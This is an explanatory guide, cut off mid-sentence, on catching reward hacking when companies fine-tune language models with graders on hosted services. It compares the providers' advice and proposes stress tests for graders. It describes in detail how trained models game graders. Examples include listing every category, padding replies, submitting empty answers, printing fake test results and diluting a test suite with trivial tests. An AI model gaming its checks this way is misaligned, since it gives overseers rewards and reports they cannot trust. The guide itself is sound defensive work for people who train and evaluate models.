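# How to catch grader exploitation in hosted reinforcement fine-tuning: provider guidance and practical checks

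## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning works and how a grader is exploited

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a language model to a task by using scores for the model's own answers. The model answers the same prompts many times, a scoring rule marks the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote in advance.

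In a hosted service, a provider such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Google runs the training on its own machines. The customer uploads prompts, chooses some settings and supplies the scoring rule, which providers call a grader or a reward function. The reward is the number the grader assigns to a response.

The grader is the training process's only source of information about what the customer wants, so if it gives high marks to useless output, training will tend to produce more of it. Grader exploitation, which most provider documents call reward hacking, is learned behaviour that raises the reward without improving the quality the customer wants. It is hard to spot because the reward, which customers naturally watch, goes up.

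### The training loop

Suppose a parcel carrier wants a model to handle complaints. For each complaint, the model must name a category (lost, late, damaged or wrongly billed) and write a short reply stating what compensation the carrier's policy allows. The carrier has 500 old complaints, each labeled with the correct category. It uses 400 for training and 100 for validation.

According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company's guide for developers, a job then runs in a cycle, and the other providers describe much the same one:

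1. The service takes a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* asks for 16.
3. The grader scores every response.
4. The service applies a policy-gradient update, a small change to the model's weights that makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.
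5. At intervals the service runs a validation step. The current model answers the validation prompts and the same grader scores the answers, but the model does not train on them.
6. The service saves a checkpoint, i.e. a copy of the model as it stands at that step, which the customer can test or deploy.

The cycle repeats until the training data run out, often after several passes ("epochs"), or until the customer stops the job.

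OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average reward on the validation set. Because the training grader also produces these rewards, a checkpoint that exploits the grader is more likely to be kept than one that doesn't. Google's service instead deploys the last checkpoint, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

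Google's sample job makes 15 passes through the data. At that setting, the carrier's 400 prompts, with 16 responses to each per pass, would produce 96,000 scored responses. A person might read only a few hundred of them.

### Types of grader

The list in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* covers most of what customers can use:

- A string check returns 1 or 0, depending on whether the response matches (or contains) a reference string.
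- A text-similarity grader measures how closely the wording resembles a reference text, using standard overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE.
- A model grader sends the response to another language model with a scoring prompt and uses the number that comes back.
- A code grader runs the customer's own Python function, without network access and with a two-minute limit.
- An endpoint grader calls a scoring program over the web. Microsoft has this type in private preview.
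- A multigrader combines the scores of several graders in an arithmetic formula.

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes two grading options. The customer can write scoring code, which runs on Amazon's Lambda service, or use a model as the judge. Google accepts function-based, model-based and custom reward functions.

The carrier picks a multigrader that takes half of the reward from a string check on the category and half from a model grader, which scores the reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it covers the relevant compensation rules. The worked example in OpenAI's guide splits the reward the same way. In early trials the model wrote responses like "Category: lost", which an exact match would have failed, so the carrier chose the looser operation, which returns 1 whenever the response contains the reference string. A response that lists all four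 categories therefore passes the string check on every complaint.

### How one response can steer the update

How hard does training push towards a response like that? For Amazon's service the general answer is public, since AWS names its training method: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The method compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. In its standard form it gives every response an "advantage":

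advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

For example, the model might write four responses to one complaint. Three name the wrong category, which scores 0 on the string check, and include a mediocre reply, which the model grader scores 0.4. The two scores count equally, so each of these responses gets 0.2. The fourth response lists all four categories and repeats every compensation rule in the policy. It scores 1 on the string check and 0.8 from the model grader for coverage, for a total of 0.9.

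The mean of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.303. The fourth response gets an advantage of (0.9 − 0.375) ÷ 0.303, or about +1.73, while the other three get about −0.58 each. (These figures use the population standard deviation; the sample version gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Training therefore reinforces one lucky find three times as strongly as it discourages each of the other three responses, even though no complaints handler would send it.

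In this calculation, when one response in a group of n beats the others and the others tie, its advantage is the square root of n − 1, whether it won by 0.7 or by 0.01. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, which reduces the advantage when the gap is tiny.) In a group of 16, the lone winner would get about +3.87. A larger group is also more likely to contain an unusual response. If the untrained model lists all four categories once in a thousand responses, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain at least one such response. Over the carrier's 6,000 groups (400 prompts, 15 passes), that is about 95 groups, even if training never raised the rate. Training would raise it each time such a response scored highest in its group.

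Later in training, the updates discourage honest answers. Suppose the model now uses the trick in three of four responses, each earning a reward of 0.9. The fourth names the single correct category in a concise reply that the model grader scores 0.4, for a total reward of 0.7. This response is the best of the four for the customer, but its advantage is −1.73. Once all four responses use the trick, their rewards tie, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the update moves the model away from the trick.

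For the same reason, a model needs some early success. If every response to a prompt fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from, and OpenAI warns that RFT cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task. OpenAI also asks customers to make tasks hard to guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. With four categories, a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time.

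It is less certain how far this applies to other services. OpenAI states only that it uses policy-gradient updates, and Google Cloud's description is no more specific. Another formula could change a given response's probability by a quite different amount, but every method of this family makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training changes a model gradually, and exploitation becomes consistent over repeated updates.

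### Exploitation and three things that resemble it

The reward could rise because the model has actually learned the carrier's policy, for instance that a late parcel qualifies for a postage refund only after three days. In that case, the model applies the rule correctly to complaints it has never seen, and claims handlers who read its replies agree that they are better.

Overfitting is a different failure, in which the model learns patterns in the 400 training complaints that do not hold elsewhere. For example, if every training complaint about one depot happened to concern damage, the model might label any complaint about that depot "damaged". Those answers are correct on the training set, so they should receive high scores from the grader. On new complaints, the shortcut produces wrong categories, and the grader gives them low scores.

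Exploitation carries over to new complaints, which is the main difference. Listing all four categories passes the string check whether a complaint comes from the training set, comes from the validation set or arrives after training. The fault is a mismatch between what the grader rewards and what the customer wants, and new prompts don't fix it. Microsoft (2026) gives a similar case from tool use, in which a model calls a tool in a way that makes no sense for the task but still satisfies the grader's pattern check.

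A grader can be broken without the model learning to exploit it. For example, the carrier's data might hold the correct answer in a field called "category", while the grader's settings refer to a field called "label". Microsoft lists this mismatch among its common pitfalls and warns that the job may fail silently or score incorrectly. If the string check then returns the same value for every response, GRPO cancels that value out when it subtracts the group mean, and the model gets no training on categories. The model may still improve its replies, so the total reward can rise and hide the fault.

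In practice, the boundary between a broken grader and an exploited one is blurry. The carrier's loose string check ranked the untrained model's ordinary answers correctly nearly every time and went wrong on a kind of response that was rare until training made it common. It could still fairly be called a bug. A grader that misjudges ordinary answers is broken from the first step, and a customer can discover that by scoring a handful of them by hand, but an exploitable grader can pass the same inspection.

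A model can exploit a grader without intending to. The training update depends on the grader's score, so a response that scores well by exploiting the grader becomes more likely, just as a good response does.

### Four things a customer can measure

Training reward is the grader's average score on the responses sampled in the current step. It varies from step to step because each step uses different prompts, so OpenAI cautions against comparing steps directly. Validation reward is the same grader's average over the whole validation set, which makes it steadier. The two can differ even in a healthy run. A sample log in OpenAI's guide shows a training reward of 0.42 and a validation reward of 0.68 at step 10 of 20, because the two figures come from different prompts.

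Both of these come from the grader, so neither can show that the grader is wrong. An independent evaluation uses something other than the grader to measure quality on prompts kept out of training. For example, the carrier might ask two claims handlers whether the model's replies to unseen complaints follow the policy, without telling them the reward each reply received. The last measure is results in use, such as how many complaints customers reopen or how much the carrier refunds in error once the model is live. These results are closest to what the carrier cares about, but they arrive late and are also affected by other events that month, such as a strike at a depot.

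The four explanations tend to leave different marks on these measures.

| | Training reward | Validation reward | Independent evaluation | Results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest learning | Rises | Rises | Rises | Usually improve |
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | No better, or worse |
| Grader exploitation | Rises | Usually rises | Stalls or falls | No better, or worse |
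| Broken grader | No reliable pattern | No reliable pattern | Moves independently of the reward | Unpredictable |

Honest learning and exploitation look alike in the first two columns, and only a measure from outside the grader separates them. Real runs don't always fit the table, though. A model can learn both the compensation policy and the category trick in the same job, and quality may then rise for a while before it falls. Overfitting can also go unnoticed if the carrier took all 500 complaints from the same month, because the validation set will share the depot quirk and the validation reward will rise along with the training reward.

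AWS and Microsoft read the first two columns differently. AWS treats a rising training reward with a falling validation reward as overfitting, while Microsoft treats a wide divergence between reward metrics as a possible sign of reward hacking. AWS's reading fits the definitions above better, at least for an exploit that works on any prompt.

### Which services exist in December 2026

OpenAI is phasing out hosted fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs, and on 2 July it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

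Reinforcement jobs at OpenAI may have ended sooner. OpenAI supports the method only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, and a mid-2026 version of its *Deprecations* page scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which could mean that it had shut down on schedule or that the shutdown had been postponed. OpenAI also scheduled Evals, the product where RFT customers could read the model's responses from each validation step, to close on 30 November 2026.

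Microsoft offers RFT on o4-mini and, by invitation only, on GPT-5. In its retirement schedule as of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the base o4-mini on 16 October 2026 and to let only existing customers keep training it after that date, until at least 16 April 2027. On that schedule, a company starting with Microsoft now would probably need an invitation to GPT-5, whose base model is due to retire in February 2027.

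Amazon began offering reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025. The launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), covered only Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. AWS has since added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. In the notice, AWS advertises average accuracy gains of 66% over base models but does not specify how it measured accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure comes from the training graders or from an independent evaluation.

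Google's service trains Gemini 3.5 Flash and is available only through a beta version of Google Cloud's API. On 15 September 2026, the company added a preview in its web console. Customers can use it to try a reward function on sample prompts before they launch a job, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Some newer services leave more of the engineering to the customer. With Tinker, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer writes the training loop as well as the rewards, and the company supplies the computing infrastructure. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* works the same way for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Customers of these services can inspect and change parts of the process that Amazon and Google run themselves.

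## What OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google advise

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all warn customers that a model may exploit the grader. They give much the same practical advice, which is to try the grader on sample answers first and to look at the model's responses as well as its scores. The warning is easier to find from some providers than from others, and Amazon supports its warning with much more evidence from real training runs than the other two do.

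### Where the warnings appear

OpenAI's warnings are in its reference documentation. In the part of its fine-tuning guide about evaluating results, OpenAI cautions that a model with a good validation reward may have overfitted, or may have learned to get high scores from the grader "without actually being correct". A companion guide, *Graders*, has a short section headed "Grader hacking". Neither guide is dated, but both included this material in June 2026, when OpenAI had already begun to close the service.

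Microsoft's fullest advice on grader exploitation appears near the end of a product announcement of 16 April 2026, among advanced advice for agents (models that call tools and act on the results). Most of it also applies to models that only write text, but a reader whose model calls no tools, such as the parcel carrier, could reasonably stop before reaching it. Microsoft's reference documentation has only one sentence on the subject, about reward metrics that diverge "significantly", and gives no figure for how much divergence is too much.

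Amazon's warnings about reward hacking are harder to find because they are in its engineering blog rather than the user guide for Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. The guide lists several worrying patterns, such as rewards that level off below 0.15 or vary more and more over time, but not reward hacking. The term is also missing from two companion pages, AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) and AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model*. AWS's blog post *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, which the aggregator AWS News Feed (2026) dates to 8 April 2026, describes reward hacking as one of the two most common ways for a job to fail.

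### Advice for before training

OpenAI suggests making a task harder to guess by splitting broad classes into narrower ones or replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones. The carrier could split each of its four categories into four (a parcel might be late because of customs, weather, a missed delivery or a wrong address), which would cut the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to about 6%. In a post on writing reward functions for Amazon's Nova models, AWS also recommends tasks that can't be solved by guessing, and lists repetitive actions as another shortcut customers should prevent.

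Making the task guess-proof wouldn't have protected the carrier, though, because its loose string check would still pass a response that listed all 16 labels. Finer classes help only if the grader accepts only one answer per response.

OpenAI also warns against lopsided data. If 70% of the carrier's complaints concerned late parcels, a model that always answered "late" would average 0.7 on the category check. OpenAI's only direct advice on loopholes is a single sentence telling customers to make the grading system hard to exploit, with no method for doing so.

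OpenAI's advice on model graders is more concrete. It asks customers to collect answers of known quality, some from a model and some from trusted experts, along with the grade each one deserves. They should then check that the grader ranks the answers in the right order. When customers later find a case that the grader gets wrong, they should add it to the test set and amend the grading prompt. OpenAI also recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers in the prompt.

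The other providers give similar advice in less detail. Microsoft wants customers to test the grader on varied, real-world inputs, not just synthetic ones. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* says a model grader should agree with people at least as often as people agree with one another. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, a guide for customers who train Nova on a dedicated cluster in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, tells everyone to test the reward function thoroughly before training. However, it suggests using known good and bad examples only in its advice for jobs whose rewards won't rise. Customers whose reward function is being exploited would have no reason to consult that advice, because their rewards do rise.

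These tests mostly catch graders that misjudge ordinary answers. The carrier's grader would rank an expert's reply above a mediocre one, and a mediocre one above a reply with the wrong category, so it would pass OpenAI's ranking test unless someone included a response that lists every category.

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS also want a baseline, the untrained model's score on the task. Microsoft suggests using 10 to 100 examples. OpenAI rules out RFT for a model that never succeeds or already gets top marks. AWS says a model that always scores zero needs supervised fine-tuning first, and one that scores above 95% may not need RFT at all. A score above 95% can also mean that the grader is too lenient, which AWS doesn't consider. A customer who gets such a score should probably read a few dozen of the responses before trusting it.

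### Disagreements over multi-part rewards and lenient graders

Microsoft's listed defences against reward hacking include partial credit across several dimensions, such as outcome, tool use and safety. In the Nova post, AWS calls a single score "too easily hacked" and recommends scoring correctness, faithfulness to the input, safety, formatting and conciseness.

Elsewhere AWS gives nearly the opposite advice. *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI*, its mid-2026 guide to training agents on multi-step tasks, warns that every added component, weight or formatting bonus gives the model another way to raise its reward without doing the task.

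Both can be right, because extra components help when a shortcut that satisfies one loses points on another, and do harm when the model can earn the points without doing the work. The carrier's grader already has two parts, and the response that listed every category and recited every rule scored 0.9 by exploiting both. A third part that deducted points for naming more than one category would have stopped it, but a politeness score would not have.

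One of AWS's training runs lends some support to the warning. *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), an AWS post about a service in which customers run their own reward code, describes training a model to ask clarifying questions before it writes a program. An early version of the reward gave a bonus for short conversations. Partly because of that bonus, the model settled on guessing in its first turn, which kept the conversation as short as possible.

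Providers also give conflicting advice on how strictly a grader should read an answer. OpenAI points out that requiring an exact match on the arguments of a tool call can fail a good answer over a trivial difference, such as 1 where the reference has 1.0, and suggests a similarity measure or a model grader instead. In the Nova post, AWS likewise asks for several ways of extracting the answer from a response. The post's sample code for classifying sentiment shows how lenient extraction can reward a wrong answer. If the code finds no answer in the expected format, it searches the response for the words "positive", "negative" and "neutral", in that order, and takes the first one it finds. A response that concludes "negative, not positive" would therefore count as "positive", and would get full marks whenever "positive" was the right answer.

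In its SageMaker guide, AWS reports that its own reward accepted answers in a looser format than the benchmark did. The model learned to drop a tag that the benchmark required, and the reward rose while the benchmark score fell. AWS now tells customers that a reward parser more lenient than the evaluation is itself a kind of reward hack.

For mathematics problems, AWS advises stripping out commas and currency signs before comparing numbers. This leniency is harmless because it gives the model no new way to earn the reward with a wrong number. Searching a whole response for anything that resembles the answer is riskier, because a model can earn the reward by mentioning the correct answer among others.

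When the model writes code and the grader runs it, the code itself can attack the grader. In the Nova Forge post AWS recommends three precautions:

- run the code in a sandbox, without credentials or network access;
- mark genuine test results with a random string, so that the model cannot print a fake result;
- check that the expected number of tests ran, so that the model cannot dilute the score with trivial tests of its own.

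AWS's sample code doesn't fully achieve the second of these, because it writes the random string into the same file as the model's program, and the program can read that file. A customer who copies the sample should keep the string somewhere the program can't reach.

### Advice for during training

Microsoft names two signs of reward hacking: evaluation scores improve while the visible quality of the output gets worse, or responses satisfy the grader without doing what the customer intended. Noticing either one requires reading the responses, so Microsoft tells customers to inspect outputs throughout training rather than wait for the final scores.

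*What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that until 2025 customers could evaluate a job only after it had finished, so a badly chosen grader or reward hacking could waste a lot of time and money. On 1 August 2025, Microsoft announced a public preview of a feature that automatically creates an evaluation job alongside each training job. Customers can use it to see the prompts, the model's responses and their grades at every checkpoint.

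Those grades come from the training grader, so if the carrier's model began to list all four categories, the exploit would be visible only in the text of the responses. In its documentation, Microsoft suggests also using these evaluations to help decide when to stop a job, since the results should improve with each evaluation if the model is learning.

Microsoft's mitigations are a mixed bag when applied to the carrier. Apart from partial credit, it recommends three things:

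- Held-out evaluation sets with varied, real-world inputs. Fresh complaints alone wouldn't expose the carrier's trick. The carrier would also have to score them in some other way, which Microsoft doesn't spell out.
- An explicit requirement for critical intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. This is useful for agents, which might otherwise get credit for a correct change that they made blindly. It has little to offer a model that only classifies and replies.
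- Deterministic grading, in which the same response always gets the same score. Microsoft's reason is that a rise in reward will then reflect a change in the model and not noise in the grader. That makes the reward curve easier to interpret, but the carrier's string check is perfectly deterministic and still passes a list of every category.

OpenAI gives customers a separate reward curve for each grader in a combined grader, and suggests using the curves to check whether the model is overfitting to one of them. The carrier would see its category score rise quickly towards 1 as the model used the trick in more responses. Real improvement could produce the same curve, so the curve would only give the carrier a reason to read some responses.

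OpenAI's service also stored the responses from every validation step. OpenAI advises comparing the last step with earlier ones to see how the model's behaviour has changed, and looking for cases where the grader is too lenient or too harsh. A customer who has doubts can pause the job, test the current checkpoint on a separate test set, and resume if the results look good. In its grader guide, OpenAI promised to make grader hacking easier to detect during training. By June 2026, the guide also had a notice that OpenAI was withdrawing graders.

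In the Bedrock post, AWS advises customers to watch for a training reward that climbs steadily while scores from human evaluators level off or fall. To see this, a customer needs people to score responses at several points during the job, but AWS doesn't say how many responses they should score, or how often. It recommends making sure the reward covers every aspect of the behaviour the customer wants, reading the model's output and revising the reward function, and penalising length if necessary. AWS calls it "verbosity hacking" when responses get much longer as the reward rises. A length penalty would have lowered the reward the carrier's model got for reciting the whole compensation policy, but would hardly have affected its reward for naming three extra categories.

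AWS describes a sharp drop in policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, as another warning sign. A drop to near zero typically means the model has collapsed into repeating a single response. This can accompany exploitation, but entropy would stay high if the model worded the same exploit differently each time.

The Nova Forge post has the most detailed advice on rewards with several parts. AWS tells customers to track how much each part varies among responses to the same prompt, because the model learns nothing from a part that never varies. This happened with the carrier's mismatched field name and also in AWS's project on clarifying questions. In that project, the model went from asking clarifying questions about 34% of the time to 96%, but the correctness of its programs barely changed. The part of the reward that measured whether the programs worked, which had the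 largest weight of the four, was returning the same value for every response.

That grader was broken rather than exploited, but one of AWS's remedies works for both problems. AWS recommends sorting transcripts by the component in doubt before reading them, because sorting by total reward can hide the problem. For the carrier, this would mean reading the responses with a perfect category score, where the lists would be obvious within minutes.

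AWS is fairly relaxed about exploitation in that post, saying that reward hacking usually shows up in the transcripts or the training curves. It is more concerned about components that stop working unnoticed. In the SageMaker guide, AWS argues that a customer who watches only the reward cannot tell whether the model is getting better at the task or at satisfying the reward. The two positions are compatible for a customer who reads transcripts, but the SageMaker position is safer for one who doesn't.

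Some of Amazon's monitoring advice is hard to carry out. In the cluster guide, as of December 2025, AWS tells customers to compare training rewards with validation rewards, but also says that the service doesn't support validation datasets during training. Customers would have to run separate evaluation jobs to get the validation rewards. AWS's newer products make inspection easier. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) introduces a service that lets customers open a record of what an agent did and the rewards it received.

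### Advice for after training

OpenAI tells customers to inspect the model's behaviour on a representative set of prompts before deploying it. For model graders, it adds a stronger test, comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A model that has hacked the grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. This is a fully independent evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest how many responses the experts should score or how large a gap should worry the customer.

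AWS advises Bedrock customers to run the tuned model and the base model on the same test prompts, including some unusual ones, and compare the results. Under the heading "Validate reward alignment", it also asks them to ensure that the model's improvements align with the reward functions used in training. This could mean checking that gains on some other measure match gains in reward, which would be useful. But customers could just as easily read it as an instruction to confirm that the reward went up, which wouldn't catch exploitation because exploiting the grader also raises the reward.

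AWS is much clearer in the SageMaker guide, where it wants customers to build an independent evaluation before they even write the reward function. Its recipe is short:

1. Set aside a fixed group of test tasks.
2. Write a small program that runs a model on them and returns one number, the share of tasks completed successfully, without using the reward.
3. Run the base model through it, along with a much stronger model for reference.
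4. If the base model never succeeds, simplify the task before going any further.
5. After training, run the tuned model through the same program and read the responses on which the reward and the evaluation disagree.

AWS gives two examples of what this protects against. In both, the reward rises while success at the task falls. An agent rewarded for tool calls learns to make as many as it can, and an agent penalised for long conversations learns to answer before it has the information it needs.

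AWS also warns that SageMaker's ready-made evaluation job scores responses with the customer's training reward. The job can show whether the model handles new prompts, but it will make a lenient grader look reliable. AWS recommends scoring the same responses again with a stricter, separate program. This may be the most useful warning in any of these documents, because many customers would otherwise assume that a tool called an evaluator was an independent check.

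However, AWS also recommends in the guide that customers use the same scoring rule for training and evaluation unless they have a concrete reason not to. If the two share a rule and differ only in their code, the evaluation can catch a bug in the code but not a mistake in the rule. If the carrier had decided that any response containing the right category was correct, two separately written programs using that rule would both have given full marks to a response listing all four categories.

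### Limits on training

None of the three providers presents early stopping mainly as a defence against exploitation. Bedrock stops a job by default when its validation metrics level off, which AWS says is to avoid overfitting and wasted computing costs. The stop would not trigger if a model was exploiting its grader and the reward was still rising. In the cluster guide, AWS advises stopping when the model reaches its target, the reward levels off, validation performance drops, or the budget runs out. A model that exploits its grader could well reach its target early.

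Microsoft pauses any job once it has cost $5,000, and the customer can then resume it or deploy the latest checkpoint. The pause protects the customer's budget and might also prompt somebody to look at the model's responses, although Microsoft doesn't suggest using it that way.

SageMaker customers can restrain the model more directly by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. According to AWS's *RFT*, they can set the penalty's weight anywhere from 0 to 0.1. A higher weight discourages the model from adopting strange new behaviour, including a trick that the original model almost never used, but it also slows useful learning. AWS says that the penalty prevents drift but doesn't mention exploitation. Its sample configuration for Nova sets the weight to 0, which turns the penalty off.

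### OpenAI's safety screening

After a job finishes, OpenAI tests the resulting model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks its deployment if too many examples in any one category fail. It applies the same screening to the checkpoint a customer gets by pausing a job. The categories are hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, expressions of intent to self-harm, help with illicit acts, propaganda, two levels of sensitive data, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies.

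None of these concerns exploitation of the customer's grader. OpenAI could hardly screen for that, since the grader is its only information about what the customer wants. A useless reply that lists four complaint categories and recites a compensation policy would pass the screening because it is inoffensive. The screening might catch an exploit by accident, for example if rewarding detailed instructions had led the model to give dangerous ones. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, to make sure that the model suits their purpose.

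### How the providers compare

OpenAI and Microsoft give no measurements to support their advice on exploitation. Microsoft's figures are about how much data to start with, and OpenAI's sample log comes from an ordinary job.

Amazon publishes many more numbers, but some are more useful than others. It doesn't explain why a reward that levels off below 0.15 is worrying while one that levels off at 0.2 is not. In the Bedrock post, Amazon shows the curves from a healthy run on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The training reward rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the validation reward levelled off at about 0.88. This gives customers an idea of what success looks like, but Amazon doesn't show an exploited run for comparison.

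The SageMaker guide has the best evidence because AWS reports a failure of its own, in which the reward climbed while the benchmark score fell. This is direct evidence that an independent evaluation can reveal problems that don't show up in the reward, but it is a single case, and AWS doesn't say how far the score fell. AWS adds that most failures in its runs became identifiable within roughly 30 training steps. No provider has compared the checks, for example by measuring whether reading 50 responses would reveal a problem sooner than an independent evaluation.

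In the table, "instructed" means the provider tells customers to carry out the check, for whatever reason, and "mentioned" means it describes the option or supplies a tool. Amazon has two rows because its manuals and blog posts differ so much. Google's row includes the console preview, where customers can try out a reward function. The rest of the row is marked "not checked", so Google may still give such advice. The guidance for Tinker, Together AI and Fireworks, another service that trains open-weight models, was not checked either.

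| Provider | Test the grader | Watch metrics | Read samples | Independent evaluation | Early stopping | Numbers or evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Instructed | Instructed | Instructed | Mentioned, for model graders | Mentioned | None |
| Microsoft | Instructed | Instructed | Instructed | Mentioned, without asking for a different scorer | Mentioned | None |
| Amazon, manuals | Instructed | Instructed | Instructed | Mentioned | Instructed, against overfitting | Thresholds for rewards, with no stated basis |
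| Amazon, blog posts | Instructed | Instructed | Instructed | Instructed, in the SageMaker guide | Mentioned; on by default in Bedrock | Examples from AWS's own runs |
| Google | Mentioned | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

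## The case for testing the grader before training

A customer can run the grader on any text before a job starts. Someone at the parcel carrier could type a reply that lists all four categories and recites the compensation policy, and see the grader score it 0.9. Fixing the string check would then take minutes. Without that test, the carrier would probably discover the fault only after paying for a training run, and would have to pay for a second run with the corrected grader.

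Testing a grader costs much less than training against it. A thousand grader calls would be about 1% of the 96,000 in the carrier's full job, with no training to pay for. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to attack the automated tests for 49 programming tasks, then checked whether the solutions that passed were incorrect. The API calls cost $14.36, whereas a job on Microsoft's service can cost $5,000 before it is automatically paused.

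Grader faults are also easier to recognise before training, because the tester wrote the bad answer and knows it is bad. Someone reading a trained model's output has to work out whether a polished reply is any good.

### Checking the order of known answers

The simplest test of this kind is OpenAI's ranking check, which compares the grader's ranking of answers with the experts' ranking. OpenAI suggests that the experts' own answers should get a grade of 1. Cases the grader once got wrong stay in the test set, so a later change to the grading prompt can't bring back an old mistake unnoticed.

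At least under GRPO, how a judge ranks answers matters more than how high or low it scores them. The update subtracts the group's mean reward, so marking every answer 0.2 too low has no effect on training. But if the judge scores a bad answer above a good one, training pushes the model toward the bad answer.

OpenAI offers two API endpoints for testing a grader. The validate endpoint checks that the grader's configuration is correct. It doesn't check for loopholes, and the carrier's grader would pass it. The run endpoint scores one response. The customer sends the grader, a row of data and the response text, and OpenAI returns the reward, each component's score, the number of tokens used and a set of error flags.

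Microsoft has offered the same two calls since August 2025. Muralidharan (2025), in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*, presents them as a way to "fail fast". The run call accepts string checks, similarity measures, code, model graders and combinations of them, according to Microsoft's *Run a grader*.

The error flags are worth checking because OpenAI gives a response a score of 0 if the code grader crashes. An empty answer may therefore fail only because the code couldn't handle it. Microsoft stops the job if too many responses cause exceptions.

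OpenAI told customers to build the ranking check in Evals, which it is withdrawing. Fine-tuning graders are on a separate timetable, so a short script that calls the run endpoint should perform the same check while that endpoint works.

### Designing a stress test

The ranking check mostly covers answers that somebody might honestly give. A stress test adds answers that nobody would give in good faith. The carrier's could run as follows:

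1. Pick about 30 complaints that cover every category and include a few awkward cases.
2. For each complaint, collect an expert's answer and several answers from the untrained model.
3. Write one bad answer of each kind listed below. A language model can draft them, but a person should confirm that each one really is bad.
4. Score everything with the exact grader, settings and data fields that the job will use. If the grader includes a model, score each answer five times.
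5. Work out the results separately for each kind of bad answer, and read every bad answer that beats an honest one.
6. Fix the grader and run the whole set again, including the good answers and some bad answers written after the fix.

These eight kinds of bad answer make a reasonable starting set:

- **Empty answers.** They cost nothing to write, and graders do accept them. In one training run in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the judge wrongly accepted 216 responses, and 200 of them contained no words at all.
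- **Refusals**, such as "I can't help with this complaint."
- **Fluent off-topic text**, for example a well-written reply to a different complaint.
- **Well-formatted wrong answers**, with every field in place and the wrong values in them.
- **Answers that list every option**, like the carrier's four categories.
- **Keyword lists.** These are most likely to work on text-similarity graders, which count overlapping words.
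- **Long, confident errors.** *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has useful recipes: replace the answer with an invented technical term, assert that a complicated derivation gives the right result without ever stating it, or reason soundly and then pick the wrong option.
- **Text copied from the prompt**, either word for word or with the question turned into a statement.

For agents, *Gaia2* (2026) describes another way to produce test cases. Its developers start with a correct sequence of actions and make changes that they know will either keep it correct or make it incorrect. The grader should reject only the incorrect versions.

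The check in step 3 is easy to skip, but it should be done. Rajan asked a model for patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. When the prompt did not include part of the real fix, 31% of the passing patches were the real fix.

The good answers in step 6 guard against the opposite error, rejecting correct work. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Good answers also reveal a grader that rejects everything. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran a popular format checker on 80 bad tool calls. It accepted none of them because it could not parse any, so a test using only bad answers would have made it look excellent.

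### Three measures

The most important number is the rate at which bad answers pass:

pass rate = bad answers that pass ÷ bad answers tried

If a grader returns only 0 or 1, a bad answer passes when it scores 1. If the grader gives partial scores, a sensible rule is to count a bad answer as passing when it scores at least as high as the untrained model's median answer to the same prompt. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so it can reinforce a bad answer that outscores the ordinary ones, even if that answer scores only 0.4.

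A grader's overall error rate can hide one kind of wrong answer that it always accepts, and a model in training needs only one such kind to exploit the grader. Ray tried 60 wrong answers on math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematics, and it accepted 17% of them. It accepted all 10 answers that included the right number somewhere in the prose but never gave it as the final answer, and it rejected the other 50. Ray's standard is strict here, and some customers might be happy to accept those 10.

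Small samples can also make the grader look more reliable than it is. If none of 30 bad answers passes, the true pass rate for answers of that kind could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Pairwise ranking accuracy puts a number on OpenAI's check:

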